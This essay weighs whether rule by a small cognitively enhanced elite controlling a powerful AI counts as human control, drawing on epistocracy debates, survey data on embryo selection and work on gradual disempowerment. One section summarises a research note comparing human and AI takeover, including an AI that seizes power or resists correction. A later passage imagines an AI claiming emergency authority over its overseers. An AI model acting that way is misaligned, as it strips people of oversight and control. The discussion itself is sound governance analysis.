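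Rulers with advanced AI may not need heirs. 80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI systems might preserve a dictator's values permanently, even after the dictator dies. An unenhanced junta could use AI this way as easily as an enhanced one, so heredity is probably a smaller danger than the AI itself.

Enhanced rulers could also claim that they deserve power because they make better decisions. They would have more support for this claim than a rich family would, and people might accept it even if the rulers' advantage were small.

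The most serious problem that enhancement adds is that fewer people might be able to check the rulers. Journalists, judges and rival politicians can examine an oligarch's reasons and expose bad ones. They could do the same with board members who had gained 7 IQ points, since the country would have about 13,000 unenhanced people with an IQ above 145. But if the board's reasoning were beyond every unenhanced person, only other enhanced people could examine it. On the medicine vote, everyone qualified to criticise the board would then belong to the group it had put first in the queue.

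KH expects enhancement to concentrate power less than AI would, because enhanced children would grow up in many families, communities and countries, and no single laboratory would control them. In the discussion below KH's post, another contributor argues that they would form a continuum rather than a separate caste. Parents would choose different amounts of enhancement, older methods would spread while newer ones appeared, and genes would determine only part of each child's ability.

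This is plausible for the 200,000 enhanced adults, who might disagree about everything. It applies less clearly to the six board members. Another commenter thinks it acceptable if 1% of enhanced people are psychopaths, because the others can deal with them. Among 200,000 people, that would mean 2,000 psychopaths and 198,000 others to restrain them. If the six seats went to enhanced people at random, there would be about a 6% chance of at least one psychopath on the board, who could not pass a motion alone. But people do not get powerful positions at random, and those who want them most may be the worst people to hold them.

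### Whether human rulers would be better than an AI

Some people who accept that the board fails the stronger readings may still think any human ruler is better than a machine. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), which Davidson calls a rough research note, compares a person or small group using AI to seize power with AI seizing power for itself. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad.

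Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, and people still benefit from such behaviour today. But developers can reward an AI for being kind and honest, and can watch its behaviour far more closely than any society watches its children. Davidson thought that the AI models of early 2025 already met human moral standards better than most humans do.

He also thinks that whoever seized power would probably have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Such a person might torture people out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to do. A human ruler might also make catastrophic mistakes that a very capable AI would avoid, though a ruler who listened to AI advice could avoid them too.

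Davidson also gives arguments for the other side. An AI that seizes power has shown that its training failed in at least one important way. He replies that the training may have failed only to make the AI accept human correction, and may still have given it fairly good values. We also know roughly what people want, but much less about what future AI systems will want. Developers will probably train later systems more on automated tasks that reward success, and less on being considerate. A human ruler might also behave better after securing power, because there would be less to gain from hurting people.

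In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter thought Davidson's own arguments made a human takeover look better on average than an AI takeover, though with a lot of uncertainty. Another argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI with unintended goals could easily cause extinction. People living under a tyrant would still have some chance of a better future.

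A third participant replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Past conquerors treated some people well partly because they needed those people's help, but a ruler served by AI would not need anyone's help. The defender of human takeover answered that most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, such as being loved, admired or feared, so a tyrant would want to keep some alive. The reply was that AI companions might satisfy these desires better than humans do.

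The chance of recovery seems the best argument for preferring human rulers. It weakens if AI can preserve a regime after its founder's death, but even a very durable tyranny, unlike extinction, might end. Davidson's argument about character concerns people who seize power, so it has much less force against members whom voters elected, or researchers whom an institution chose for their altruism, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

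Neither a takeover by AI nor a takeover by a few people leaves the public in control, whichever is worse. Comparing the two can help someone decide, for instance, how much risk of oligarchy to accept in exchange for less risk from AI, but it gives no reason to call an oligarchy "control by humanity".

### Control by many people as a way of correcting mistakes

Rulers make mistakes, so people who care only about good results also have a reason to want wide control. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Roman slaveholders were not all stupid or unusually wicked, but they had little reason to question slavery, and the people with the best reason had no say. Greater intelligence might help the six enhanced members notice some errors, but it would not give them the experience of the 9.8 million people who had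 gone without medicine.

Chin and colleagues attribute part of civilisation's resilience to its variety. Different peoples and institutions fail for unrelated reasons, so a single shock rarely brings down all of them. A simple calculation shows how this helps and where it does not. Suppose any group deciding on a policy has a one in five chance of making a serious mistake.

| Arrangement | Chance that everyone suffers the mistake | Chance that somebody makes it |
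|---|---|---|
| One board decides for all | 20% | 20% |
| Five independent groups each decide for a fifth of the population | 0.03% | 67% |

If the mistake is a bad school curriculum, five groups are better than one, because at least one will almost certainly avoid it and the others can copy what worked. But only one group has to release an AI that kills everyone, so for that mistake five groups are more than three times as dangerous as one. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a sole AI developer would feel less competitive pressure to neglect safety, and that concentrating power might reduce the risk of war and of biological attacks. But it argues that regulation, international cooperation and better safety techniques could also reduce these risks.

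People can share control of one AI without each group building its own. A country can have a single board and a single AI and still let all 10 million adults dismiss the board, so they can end a harmful policy without building a rival system. Dismissing the board cannot undo a fatal mistake, so irreversible decisions also need a delay in which outsiders can object. Chin and colleagues similarly defend the slowness of international institutions because it gives people time to check that a new goal benefits them.

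### The nine-seat board under the four readings

The table covers boards whether or not the public can dismiss them. It assumes that the board members, not the AI, make the decisions.

| Reading | Six enhanced members whom nobody can dismiss | Six unenhanced oligarchs whom nobody can dismiss | Any nine members whom all adults elect and can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI has the final say | Pass | Pass | Pass |
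| Some humans have the final say | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Humanity has it through an open procedure | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Every adult keeps a real share | Fail | Fail | Depends on whether people can follow and contest decisions |

The open-procedure reading fits the phrase "control by humanity" best. The weaker readings would count rule by a board that let most of the population die, while the real-share reading sets a standard that few governments have ever met. Still, part of the real-share reading is hard to give up, because people need to know what they are voting about.

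Suppose the country elects six board members like the heavily edited man. Every adult can vote to dismiss them, so the board satisfies the open-procedure reading. But unenhanced voters can't follow the members' reasons and have to judge them by results. They will notice if the board leaves them without medicine, and can then dismiss it. If the board gives the AI a goal that will harm them in thirty years, they can't find out before the next election.

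## Whether greater ability gives a right to decide for others

Voters who cannot follow the board's reasons can still vote to dismiss it. Supporters who think the board is doing well may see this as a defect, because 9.8 million people could overturn a decision they don't understand. To justify keeping the six enhanced members in office against the voters' wishes, these supporters would have to show that greater ability gives a person a right to decide for others. The bioethicist Daniel Wikler has made such an argument, based on how societies already treat adults with intellectual disabilities.

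### Wikler's farm and city

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes the central passage of Wikler's argument, which comes from a chapter in the book *Human Enhancement*. Wikler observes that people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities may not seem slow to themselves on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to a city. Their abilities have not changed. He reasons roughly as follows:

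1. Whether a person is competent depends partly on their surroundings.
2. The abler majority arranges society to suit itself, and nobody has a natural right that rules out every arrangement in which less able people do badly.
3. People who cannot manage in that society need supervision, so society takes away some of their rights to protect them from serious harm, while leaving them as much free choice as it can.
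4. If enhanced people became the abler group and arranged society to suit themselves, ordinary adults would be where people with intellectual disabilities are now.

Wikler concludes that enhanced people could be within their rights to take away some of our rights. In reply to the objection that self-appointed guardians deserve suspicion, he wonders whether "the shoes just hurt because they would be on our feet", meaning that we object only because we would be the ones losing rights. He doesn't assume that enhanced people would be selfish or have a higher moral status. Buchanan's defence of equal moral status would therefore not answer him, because a person with a guardian can have the same moral status as the guardian.

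Wikler's account of guardianship leaves out limited guardianship, a milder arrangement for someone who might, for example, need help with a mortgage but not with deciding where to live. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, an article whose title uses the language of its time, questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing. It argues that limited guardianship can give people more freedom while still giving them the protection they need. *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) also argues that the decisions of people with marginal autonomy should be respected in some ways, even though these people need protection from harm.

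The article on guardianship also argues that parents, professionals and legal advocates should share in decisions for people who cannot make their own. A person's need for a guardian therefore does not determine who the guardian should be, and courts do not choose guardians on intelligence alone. An unenhanced adult who got lost in a society built by enhanced people might need help with particular tasks, perhaps from someone he chose. Since Wikler wants to preserve as much free choice as possible, he has a reason to prefer such help to taking away that person's vote.

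### Whether the argument works for a minority

Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, describes Wikler's argument as being about an enhanced majority restricting the liberties of an unenhanced minority. But in the country with the nine-seat board, enhanced people are 2% of adults. They live with laws, forms and schools that suit the other 98%, and they could not change these without control of the AI.

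Whether a city's complexity is justified also depends on how many residents can cope with it. If only a few can't, its defenders can say that nearly everyone benefits and that simplifying everything would cost a great deal. That defence fails if 200,000 people gain and 9.8 million can no longer cope.

Supporters of the enhanced minority could answer that everyone might gain. Douglas reports that Buchanan expects enhancement to make people more productive, which could benefit the unenhanced through lower prices, faster science and help against pandemics and climate change. A society might cure ordinary adults' diseases even if they could not navigate it. But those adults are competent before the change, so they can decide for themselves whether the cures are worth the loss of control.

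Even a small minority could put most unenhanced adults under guardianship if it steered the most capable AI. Suppose the board has the AI take over medical care, banking and taxes, and the AI designs procedures so complicated that only 30% of unenhanced adults can use them without help. The other 6.86 million could no longer manage their own affairs, and the board could appoint guardians for them. This would be the situation Wikler describes, except that a minority would have arranged it.

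But the board would have caused the incompetence it cited as its reason for taking control. If a trustee drugs an elderly client and then applies to manage her money because she is confused, his application is outrageous even though her confusion is real.

Wikler could reply that the people who built cities also made some of their neighbours incompetent, and that we don't think the builders lost the right to protect those neighbours. But the builders had no easy way to avoid this. An AI that can run a country's banks could presumably also explain them in plain language, fill in forms for customers, or keep the old procedures going alongside the new ones. If the board could easily have enabled people to cope and chose not to, those people are entitled to better procedures, and the board gains no right to govern them.

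### Competence as a threshold

Gentzel replies to Wikler from classical liberalism, which gives individual freedom priority over other people's views of what is good for a person. In Gentzel's view, classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not allow enhanced people to do the same to ordinary adults.

Greater ability gives no right to decide for others if competence is a threshold, a level that entitles everyone who reaches it to run their own life. A patient who understands her diagnosis may refuse an operation, even if another patient would understand it better. The political philosopher David Estlund (2019) defends a similar limit in *Epistocratic Paternalism*. He thinks paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices because one could improve on them, is sometimes justified when a person falls below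 some level of competence and interference would prevent serious mistakes. But he doubts that one person may override another who is quite competent just because the first is more competent. Otherwise a professor could overrule most people's choices, and a genius could overrule the professor's.

Ordinary adults would have drawn this threshold themselves, just below their own level. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, raises a similar suspicion about moral status. Most people believe that killing a human being with very severe cognitive limitations is as wrong as killing anyone else, yet they accept the killing of animals with comparable abilities. McMahan thinks nobody has shown how to reconcile these beliefs. He then imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. If large differences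 in ability don't affect moral status among humans, we might hope to have the same status as supra-persons. But McMahan finds it "too congenial to be true" that a single threshold would have all animals below it and both us and supra-persons above it.

He concedes that his speculations prove nothing, and he suspects Buchanan is right that having more of our existing capacities would not raise anyone's status. A new kind of capacity might raise it, such as directly experiencing another person's mental states while reflecting on them from one's own point of view.

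McMahan's suspicion is fair, but there is a better reason for the threshold for competence than convenience. The right to run one's own life depends on having the abilities needed to do so, such as understanding information, weighing it and having some idea of how one wants to live. Most adults have these abilities. An enhanced person might make better choices for a neighbour, but the neighbour would no longer be running his own life. Protection against being killed is also separate from authority over others. People with the most severe cognitive limitations have full protection but do not govern anyone. Even if supra-persons had stronger protection than we do, they would need a further argument for a right to rule us.

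A more serious difficulty is that the required level of competence may depend on the decision. On some accounts of medical consent, patients need more understanding as the risk rises, so a patient may need to understand less to accept a blood test than to refuse a life-saving operation. Few decisions are riskier than setting the goals of a country's most capable AI, and ordinary adults might not be competent to make that one. But enhanced people might not be either, since they could be more able than others and still not able enough. If nobody is competent to set a system's goals, that is a reason not to build it.

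Hanson uses Wikler's passage to challenge paternalists, asking whether people who think their superior minds justify ruling others would accept rule by future people with greatly enhanced minds. A parent who decides for a small child can consistently say no, because the child is below the threshold and the parent is not. Someone who wants to overrule competent adults just because he judges better cannot consistently refuse, and the six enhanced members would be claiming to rule for that reason.

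The threshold protects people's control over their own lives, but the board's decisions affect everybody. Estlund points out that political decisions mostly affect other people, which might make it easier to justify interfering with those decisions. A voter who is able to choose her own doctor may still help choose a disastrous health policy. So someone could accept everything Gentzel says about civil liberties and still want the enhanced to have more political power.

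### Extra votes for the abler

Epistocracy gives more political power to people judged more knowledgeable or competent. John Stuart Mill proposed a mild version in the nineteenth century, in which every adult would have at least one vote and highly educated people would have more. According to Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Mill had two motives. He thought political institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others, and he wanted to stop the most numerous class from being able to control politics without giving reasons to anyone else.

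Applied to the country with the nine-seat board, extra votes for the 200,000 enhanced adults would have the following effects.

| Votes per enhanced adult | Enhanced share of all votes | Largest unenhanced majority that a united enhanced group could outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 51% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 53% |
| 10 | 16.9% | 60% |
| 50 | 50.5% | 100% |
| 98 | 66.7% | 100% |

With 50 votes each, enhanced people would cast 10.0 million votes against 9.8 million from everyone else, so they could win every election even if all the unenhanced voted against them. That would defeat one purpose of Mill's proposal, which was to prevent a single class from controlling politics. To avoid this, each enhanced person could have at most 48 votes. The enhanced have an even larger majority on the board, where they hold two thirds of the seats. They would need 98 votes each to have the same share of the vote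 in an election.

Mill's reasoning does not favour the enhanced if the enhancement is small. Suppose the country gave extra votes to everyone with an IQ above 145. If the enhanced had only the gain from embryo selection, unenhanced people would get more than nine tenths of the extra votes.

Mill also said that people should be able to understand the grounds for someone else's greater influence and see that they are just. He thought a privilege would not offend anyone's sense of justice if it was open to anyone who could meet its conditions. A rule that gave extra votes for genetic enhancement would fail this test, because an adult whose parents did not select or edit her as an embryo can never qualify, whereas an adult without a degree can, at least in principle, get one.

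The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further than Mill and defends restricting the vote to competent people. He compares voting to driving, where it would be unjust to bar atheists but not every restriction is unjust. He thinks democracies, which used to exclude people from power for bad reasons, should perhaps begin to exclude people for good reasons.

The comparison does little to support control by the enhanced. A driving test sets a minimum, and a racing driver who passes it gets the same licence as anyone else. As a crude example, suppose the country let only adults with an IQ of at least 85 vote. About 84% of the unenhanced would qualify, or 8.2 million people, along with about 93% of those selected as embryos, or 186,000. The enhanced share of the electorate would rise from 2.0% to 2.2%. Brennan's argument may be a reason to exclude the least competent voters, but it isn't a reason to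 give the most competent ones control.

### Estlund's objection and its limits

Estlund does not deny that some people are wiser than others, and he accepts that a country tends to govern itself better if more of its people are well educated. But he assumes that people may reject a form of government if they have a reasonable objection to it, even a mistaken one, and he thinks they can reasonably doubt that a country would govern itself better by giving its educated minority more votes. The educated may share some bias that cancels out the benefit of their education. In Estlund's example, the people who seek education happen to be more racist than others, and remain so afterwards.

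Landa and Pevnick (2019) call this the demographic objection. They list it alongside the disagreement objection, that people can reasonably disagree about who is politically wise. They say most democratic theorists think the two objections together make epistocracy unjustifiable.

Both objections apply to the enhanced. An IQ test cannot show who judges wisely about power, and people who agree about the scores can disagree about what they show. If embryo screening remains expensive, most enhanced people will come from well-off families. They might underestimate how hard it is to go without medicine, even if they wish everyone well. A government lottery for enhancement could weaken the demographic objection by making the enhanced resemble everyone else in wealth, region and religion, but it could not remove the bias that came from being enhanced. The vote that put enhanced people first in line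 for the medicine could have happened whatever families they came from.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's objection does not block every kind of epistocracy. This seems right for narrow kinds. Reasonable people might disagree about who is wise and still agree that only engineers should certify bridges. Similarly, a country might give six enhanced researchers the last word on whether a shutdown mechanism works, under a law that all adults could repeal. That would not mean the same six should choose what the AI is for.

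Enhancement might make people morally better as well as cleverer, which would strengthen the case for giving them power. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (Sparrow 2014) considers drugs or other treatments that made people reliably more moral. If democracy only requires elites to compete in elections, as some theorists think, a country might improve its government by restricting office to the morally enhanced while letting everyone vote them out. Sparrow thinks the case would be most compelling if the rulers had both moral and cognitive enhancements. Such rulers would resemble the visibly altruistic researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares want. But Sparrow thinks this conclusion should make people who believe in political equality suspicious of moral enhancement, and he doubts that the science will work.

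He also warns that a bogus science of enhancement could help an elite stay in power. The elite might believe in its superiority, or know the claim was false but find it useful. Similarly, a cognitive enhancement that a company advertises as adding 14 points may really add 7, and a ruling group would have a reason to quote the higher figure.

None of these objections shows that rule by the enhanced would be wrong if everyone agreed that they were wiser and unbiased. Sparrow mentions that equal political rights help keep a country stable, because people without them might revolt. But if that were the only reason for equality, there would be no reason for it once the rulers had an AI that made revolt hopeless.

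Estlund examines a reason for equal voting that could apply even if some people were better at making decisions. Under equal voting, a voter on the losing side still has to obey laws she opposed, but nobody has legal power over another person that the other person does not have over them. He treats the right to this symmetry as a hypothesis and asks whether a large enough gap in competence could override it, much as it overrides a child's claim to be left alone. He thinks defenders of democracy can't ignore this possibility, though they may be able to answer it. A difference of 7 IQ points is clearly too small to override such a right, but the gap between people like the heavily edited man and everyone else might be large enough.

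### Whether the same reasoning would let AI rule

People who want enhanced humans to control AI usually expect AI to become far more capable than any unenhanced person. This is a problem for anyone who says that ability gives a right to rule. Suppose experts can later check the answers to 100 policy questions. The unenhanced public answers 60 correctly, a group of six enhanced people answers 70, and the AI answers 90. If a lead of 10 is enough to give the six authority over the public, the AI's lead of 20 gives it authority over the six. No required lead would let the six rule the public without also letting the AI rule the six. If the required lead is more than 30, neither the six nor the AI has authority over anyone.

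Aristotle's argument against rule by the few wisest people makes the problem worse. As Estlund explains, Aristotle thought a larger group that includes them would often decide better, just as several top students working together would beat the best one on a test. This argument counts against rule by a board whose members are only slightly abler than everyone else. But Aristotle allowed an exception for someone so much wiser that consulting others could only do harm. He thought that person ought to rule and that it would be ridiculous for others to claim authority over them. An AI is closer to this exception than any living person is on the tasks where people working with the AI already do worse than the AI alone.

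A defender of the enhanced can point out that they are mortal, have children and depend on the same air and water as everyone else, so their interests overlap with ours far more than an AI's might. This is a good reason to prefer human rulers over an AI, but ordinary people share those interests even more fully. The overlap is also a matter of degree. The six voted for their own group when medicine was scarce, and an AI built to care only about patients might have done better.

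Another difference is accountability. A court can imprison a corrupt official, while it is unclear what punishing an AI would achieve. But nobody can imprison a board that controls the courts, and engineers can at least switch off an AI that still obeys them. If rulers must be accountable to be justified, the six's greater ability would not justify their rule while nobody could remove them.

A defender might also appeal to moral standing. Citizens have a claim to share in government because they matter in their own right and have to live under its laws. On this view, present AI systems may have no such claim, although excluding them would be harder to justify if they turned out to have interests of their own. But every unenhanced adult already has this claim, so each of these reasons for keeping the AI out is also a reason for giving unenhanced people a say.

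The defender could combine standing with ability by saying that only humans may govern, and that the ablest humans should. This is consistent, and many rules work the same way. A country may limit its presidency to citizens, for example, and let voters look for the best candidate among them. But the defender then has to explain why better decisions matter enough to override equality among humans but not the rule that humans must govern. If preventing disasters comes first, the AI should rule whenever it would prevent more of them, but if having a say in one's own government comes first, the 9.8 million should have a say too.

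Someone could hold that keeping humans in charge justifies a large loss in the quality of decisions, while equality among humans justifies only a small one. That position would allow rule by the enhanced and forbid rule by AI. But it does not rest on ability alone, and its defenders would have to justify both judgments in terms that unenhanced people could accept.

### What the six members could claim

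If the six members of the nine-seat board take stimulants or came from selected embryos, they have no claim to special authority, because the other adults are competent by any ordinary standard and thousands of them are cleverer than most of the six. Voters may still elect the six, as they may elect anyone.

Six members like the heavily edited man could claim more. Other people would have good reason to take their advice on technical matters, and voters might give them binding authority over some of those matters. But having good reason to choose someone doesn't give that person a right to be chosen. The best surgeon in the country has no right to operate on a patient who refuses, even if the patient is making a mistake. The six also had no relevant expertise on the medicine vote. All 10 million adults needed the drug equally, so the question was how to treat people fairly, and the six had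 a personal stake in the answer.

Equality is hardest to defend when the public makes a catastrophic mistake. Suppose the public votes to give the AI a goal that would kill everyone, and only the six can see this. It would be absurd to insist that they carry out the decision. They could refuse without gaining a right to govern, just as a lifeguard may close a beach without running the town. But the public could not check whether the danger was real, so the six could claim an emergency whenever they disliked a result. An AI that foresaw a disaster too complicated for the six to understand could claim the same power over them.

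## How unenhanced people would lose influence

The 9.8 million unenhanced adults could lose their influence over the board's decisions even if nobody claimed a right to rule and they kept every legal right they have now, including the vote. Any of four things could cause this: uneven use of enhancement, rulers needing fewer people's cooperation, decisions that outsiders can't check, or a first generation of enhanced people who stick together. A country could measure signs of each.

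### Refusing an enhancement that anyone could have

Most warnings about a genetic elite begin with a technology that only rich people can buy. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) objects that this starting point makes the conclusion too easy, because it leaves unexplained why the government failed to ban the technology or widen access to it. He instead imagines a country that holds free elections, protects civil liberties and regulates the technology well. The enhancements are safe and clearly benefit the people who have them, raising intelligence, health and lifespan. Most people can afford them, the government may subsidise them, and nobody is forced to use them.

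Bognar adds one unfavourable condition he calls crucial, which is that many citizens distrust the government, scientists and large companies, and that rival political camps get their news from separate sources.

In such a country, he expects many people to refuse the treatments. The science is hard to follow, government agencies approve the treatments, and a few big firms sell them. People who already distrust governments and firms therefore suspect a hidden purpose. Some believe genes define human nature and editing them destroys human dignity. Others assume nature is safe and technology dangerous, and most people weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain. Politicians can win support by feeding the suspicion.

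People with more education would be more likely to accept enhancement for their children. Over time, their descendants would become cleverer and healthier, cooperate more with one another and take the best jobs, while the descendants of refusers would lose social status. Bognar allows that parents would choose different amounts of enhancement, so there might be no sharp line between two groups, but he expects the gap between the most and least enhanced to grow with each new technique.

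### What the refusers could claim

Bognar then considers what the government should do under liberal theories of justice. John Rawls's theory permits economic inequality if people have a fair chance at good positions and the inequality benefits the worst off. Cleverer people might make everybody richer, including the worst off, but unenhanced people would not have a fair chance at good positions because they could not compete on equal terms. The government couldn't fix this by offering them enhancement, since they have already turned it down.

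Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Refusing enhancement looks like a choice, because we expect adults to respond to evidence, but it also looks like bad luck, because someone who grows up among people who distrust doctors will probably distrust them too. Some luck egalitarians separate choice from luck by asking what society could reasonably expect a person to avoid. Bognar replies that users and refusers would disagree about what that is. He thinks both groups could agree that society should not expect anyone to use enhancement, since the decision is private. He infers that the refusers' disadvantage comes from choice and that the state has no duty of justice to compensate them, a result he calls "surprising and somewhat disturbing".

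The inference is doubtful. Under the rule he describes, a disadvantage counts as bad luck if society could not reasonably have expected the person to avoid it. If society can't reasonably expect people to use enhancement, it can't reasonably expect them to avoid the disadvantages of being unenhanced, so the rule would favour compensating them.

Bognar's conclusion fits people who refuse drugs or implants better than it fits the children of people who refused embryo screening. Parents choose or edit embryos, so an unenhanced adult in this country never turned anything down. In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues think it implausible that people are responsible for having, or lacking, an enhancement that only their parents could have chosen. They would judge an adult who refused a safe enhancement for no intelligible reason more harshly, comparing them to someone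 who turned down an education on frivolous grounds.

Relational egalitarians care about whether citizens deal with one another as equals, without domination or exploitation. They can argue that large genetic differences would lead to differences in wealth and then in power, so the government should step in before one group rules the other. Bognar grants the prediction for the sake of argument but raises a conflict with another liberal principle, that the state should stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. A state that restricts enhancement sides with those who think editing genes violates human dignity, while one that leaves the choice to parents lets the hierarchy form. He concludes that, under the standard theories, either nothing is wrong with the divided society or liberal values conflict with each other.

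This dilemma arises only if restricting enhancement is the one way to prevent domination. A country could instead leave parents free to choose and restrict who may control its AI. Who was to blame also matters little when judging whether humans are in control, because if 9.8 million people lost their say after their parents believed a conspiracy theory, they would still have no say.

Bognar mentions in a footnote that the enhanced might not end up in power. Politicians might use distrust of the elite to win power for the unenhanced and even to oppress the enhanced. That is a real possibility if the unenhanced have 98% of the votes and votes decide who controls the AI.

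### Who says they would use it

Survey evidence supports part of this story. In January 2022, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked 6,823 Americans how likely they would be to use embryo screening or gene editing to raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. Respondents had to assume that the service was free and safe, and that they were already having IVF. The average answer was 43% for screening and 34% for gene editing. For screening, the average was 48% among people with at least a bachelor's degree and 40% among everyone else.

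Education makes a small difference in the direction Bognar expects, but both groups would be split between people who accept the technology and people who refuse it. People told that nine in ten parents used screening also put their own chance of using it 5 percentage points higher than people told that one in ten did. This effect may help a technology spread once it becomes common, though in a polarised country each camp might look only at what its own members do. Meyer and colleagues point out that most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 poll, but over 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born.

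*Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, 2026) measures whether people want genetic information about embryos separately from whether they use it. According to the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos*, 65% of the Americans surveyed would test embryos for low IQ, compared with 79% for heart disease. Other participants saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and had to pick one. A raised chance of low IQ made them 32 percentage points less likely to choose an embryo, close to the 40 points for heart disease. People who would hesitate to request a score may therefore act on one that a clinic gives them. The choices were hypothetical, and the study tested avoiding low IQ, which probably sounds more acceptable than seeking high IQ.

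Opinion also seems easy to move. In a 2023 survey by researchers at Harvard Medical School, 72% of Americans approved of polygenic embryo screening in general, but only about a third approved of it for traits unrelated to disease (Dutchen, 2024, *Study Reveals Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*). In a second survey, approval was 28 points lower among people who saw a list of possible repercussions at the start instead of the end (MedBound Times, *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*). That is more than three times the gap Meyer and colleagues found between education groups, and it suggests that the politicians in Bognar's story could sway opinion.

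The public may be more favourable to enhancement than experts are, whereas he imagines experts promoting it to a suspicious public. The geneticist Shai Carmi told MIT Technology Review (2023) that the findings by Meyer and colleagues support the existence of a gap between researchers and health professionals, who are generally negative, and a more favourable public.

Implants are much less popular. In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, 20% of Americans said they would want a brain chip to process information better and 78% said they would not. Women and highly religious people were the most opposed, but even among men and less religious people, no more than a third wanted one. If chips became widespread, 60% expected most people to feel pressure to get one, and 57% expected the gap between rich and poor to widen.

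None of this explains why only 2% of the adults in the hypothetical country are enhanced. If screening were free and safe for every pregnancy and 40% of parents used it, there would be 4 million enhanced adults. If only parents already having IVF could use it, and IVF accounted for 5% of births, the same 40% uptake would produce 200,000. A minority this small therefore suggests a barrier of cost or access, because widespread refusal alone would leave a larger enhanced group. The warning sign for Bognar's path is a gap in uptake between trusting and distrustful groups that keeps widening after enhancement becomes free.

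### Rulers who need fewer people

Governments respond to their people partly because people vote and protest, and partly because governments could not function without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the second reason has mattered more than we notice, because it has always been present. States need workers to tax, officials to carry out policies, and soldiers and police to keep order. Even a dictator must avoid mistreating the people he recruits his security forces from, because those forces could overthrow him or stand aside while others did. Officials and soldiers can also refuse particular orders.

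AI could remove these dependencies one at a time. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which rely on oil revenue or similar income. Rulers there tax their citizens less, so they have less reason to listen to them, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and other important groups. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil money, but its democracy was long established before it found the oil.

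Suppose taxes on people's work supply 80% of the hypothetical country's public revenue. If half the workers strike, the government loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If AI does most of the work and taxes on people's work supply only 10% of revenue, the same strike costs the government 5% of its revenue, and it can wait for the strike to end.

The medicine vote shows the same change among the state's own staff. A health service staffed by humans would need warehouse workers, drivers and nurses to take 150,000 doses past sick people to the enhanced. If 2% of those workers were enhanced, as in the population, the other 98% would be delivering medicine that they and their families could not have. Many would refuse. In a police force of 20,000, only about 400 officers would be enhanced. If machines delivered the doses and guarded the warehouses, the board would need none of these people.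 It could also use the medicine to reward supporters, since 150,000 doses are enough for only three quarters of the enhanced.

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate administration because it is cheaper, because rival countries may gain an advantage by doing so, and because obedient AI officials don't take bribes or build power bases of their own. Citizens might see less crime and better services, so they could regard the change as a success even as they lost leverage over the government.

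The argument is a forecast, since no state has yet replaced its officials and soldiers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that power will pass to AI systems themselves, because whoever insists on human decisions will lose to competitors who don't. The six enhanced members would face that pressure too, and could become as dispensable as the police officers.

Nine unenhanced rulers could stop needing the public in the same way. At most, enhanced people might keep some leverage for longer if they could still do work that AI could not. The warning sign is a fall in the number of people who would have to cooperate for the board to carry out an unpopular order. The share of public revenue that comes from ordinary people's work is a cruder measure but easier to obtain.

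### Decisions that outsiders cannot check

Kulveit and colleagues describe a government in which elections continue but mean less. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says. As laws become more complex, people find it harder to use them against the state, and a critic who doesn't know the reasons for an official decision can't easily show that it was wrong.

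Public affairs are already complex. Jefferson and colleagues cite an estimate that completing a US tax return takes an IQ of about 90, which would put it beyond more than a fifth of adults. Those people still have some influence over taxation, because they can ask an accountant, read a newspaper or vote for a party whose experts have studied the budget. But they need some people who are able to check the government and don't depend on it.

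Unenhanced people could lose these helpers if accountants, journalists and opposition politicians all consulted the same AI that drafted the decision and repeated its reasoning without testing it. This could happen even in a country with no enhanced people. If the board members were like the heavily edited man, critics might be unable to follow their reasoning even with an AI of their own.

One sign of the loss would be that independent reviewers catch fewer mistakes. An auditor could test this by inserting ten known errors into the reasons given for a sample of decisions each year. If the reviewers found eight of them one year and two a few years later, the public would have lost most of its ability to check the board, even if the board had become more open. Counting published documents would not detect the loss, since an AI can produce explanations of any length.

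### A first cohort that sticks together

Benson-Tilsen favours enhancement, but his *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists ways that greatly increasing some people's intelligence, perhaps by 30 to 50 IQ points, might make a catastrophe from AI more likely. He says he doesn't believe all of them as stated, though some give him pause. Several also bear on who would govern whom, a question he doesn't address.

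The first people to gain a great deal from enhancement might form a close community. They would then tend to make the same mistakes and be worse at noticing one another's. Other people might trust them too much, as they might themselves, and together the enhanced might persuade the public to let them take risks with AI. Being the cleverest people around could make them overconfident about when to break rules. Parents who enhance a child despite public disapproval might also raise children who care less about the rules, or recruit them to the parents' causes.

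Shared opinions could therefore weaken the board in the same way as implants that all run the same model. Suppose each of the six enhanced members has a one in five chance of publicly opposing a harmful plan. The chance that at least one will oppose it is about 74% if they decide independently, but only 20% if they always make the same choice.

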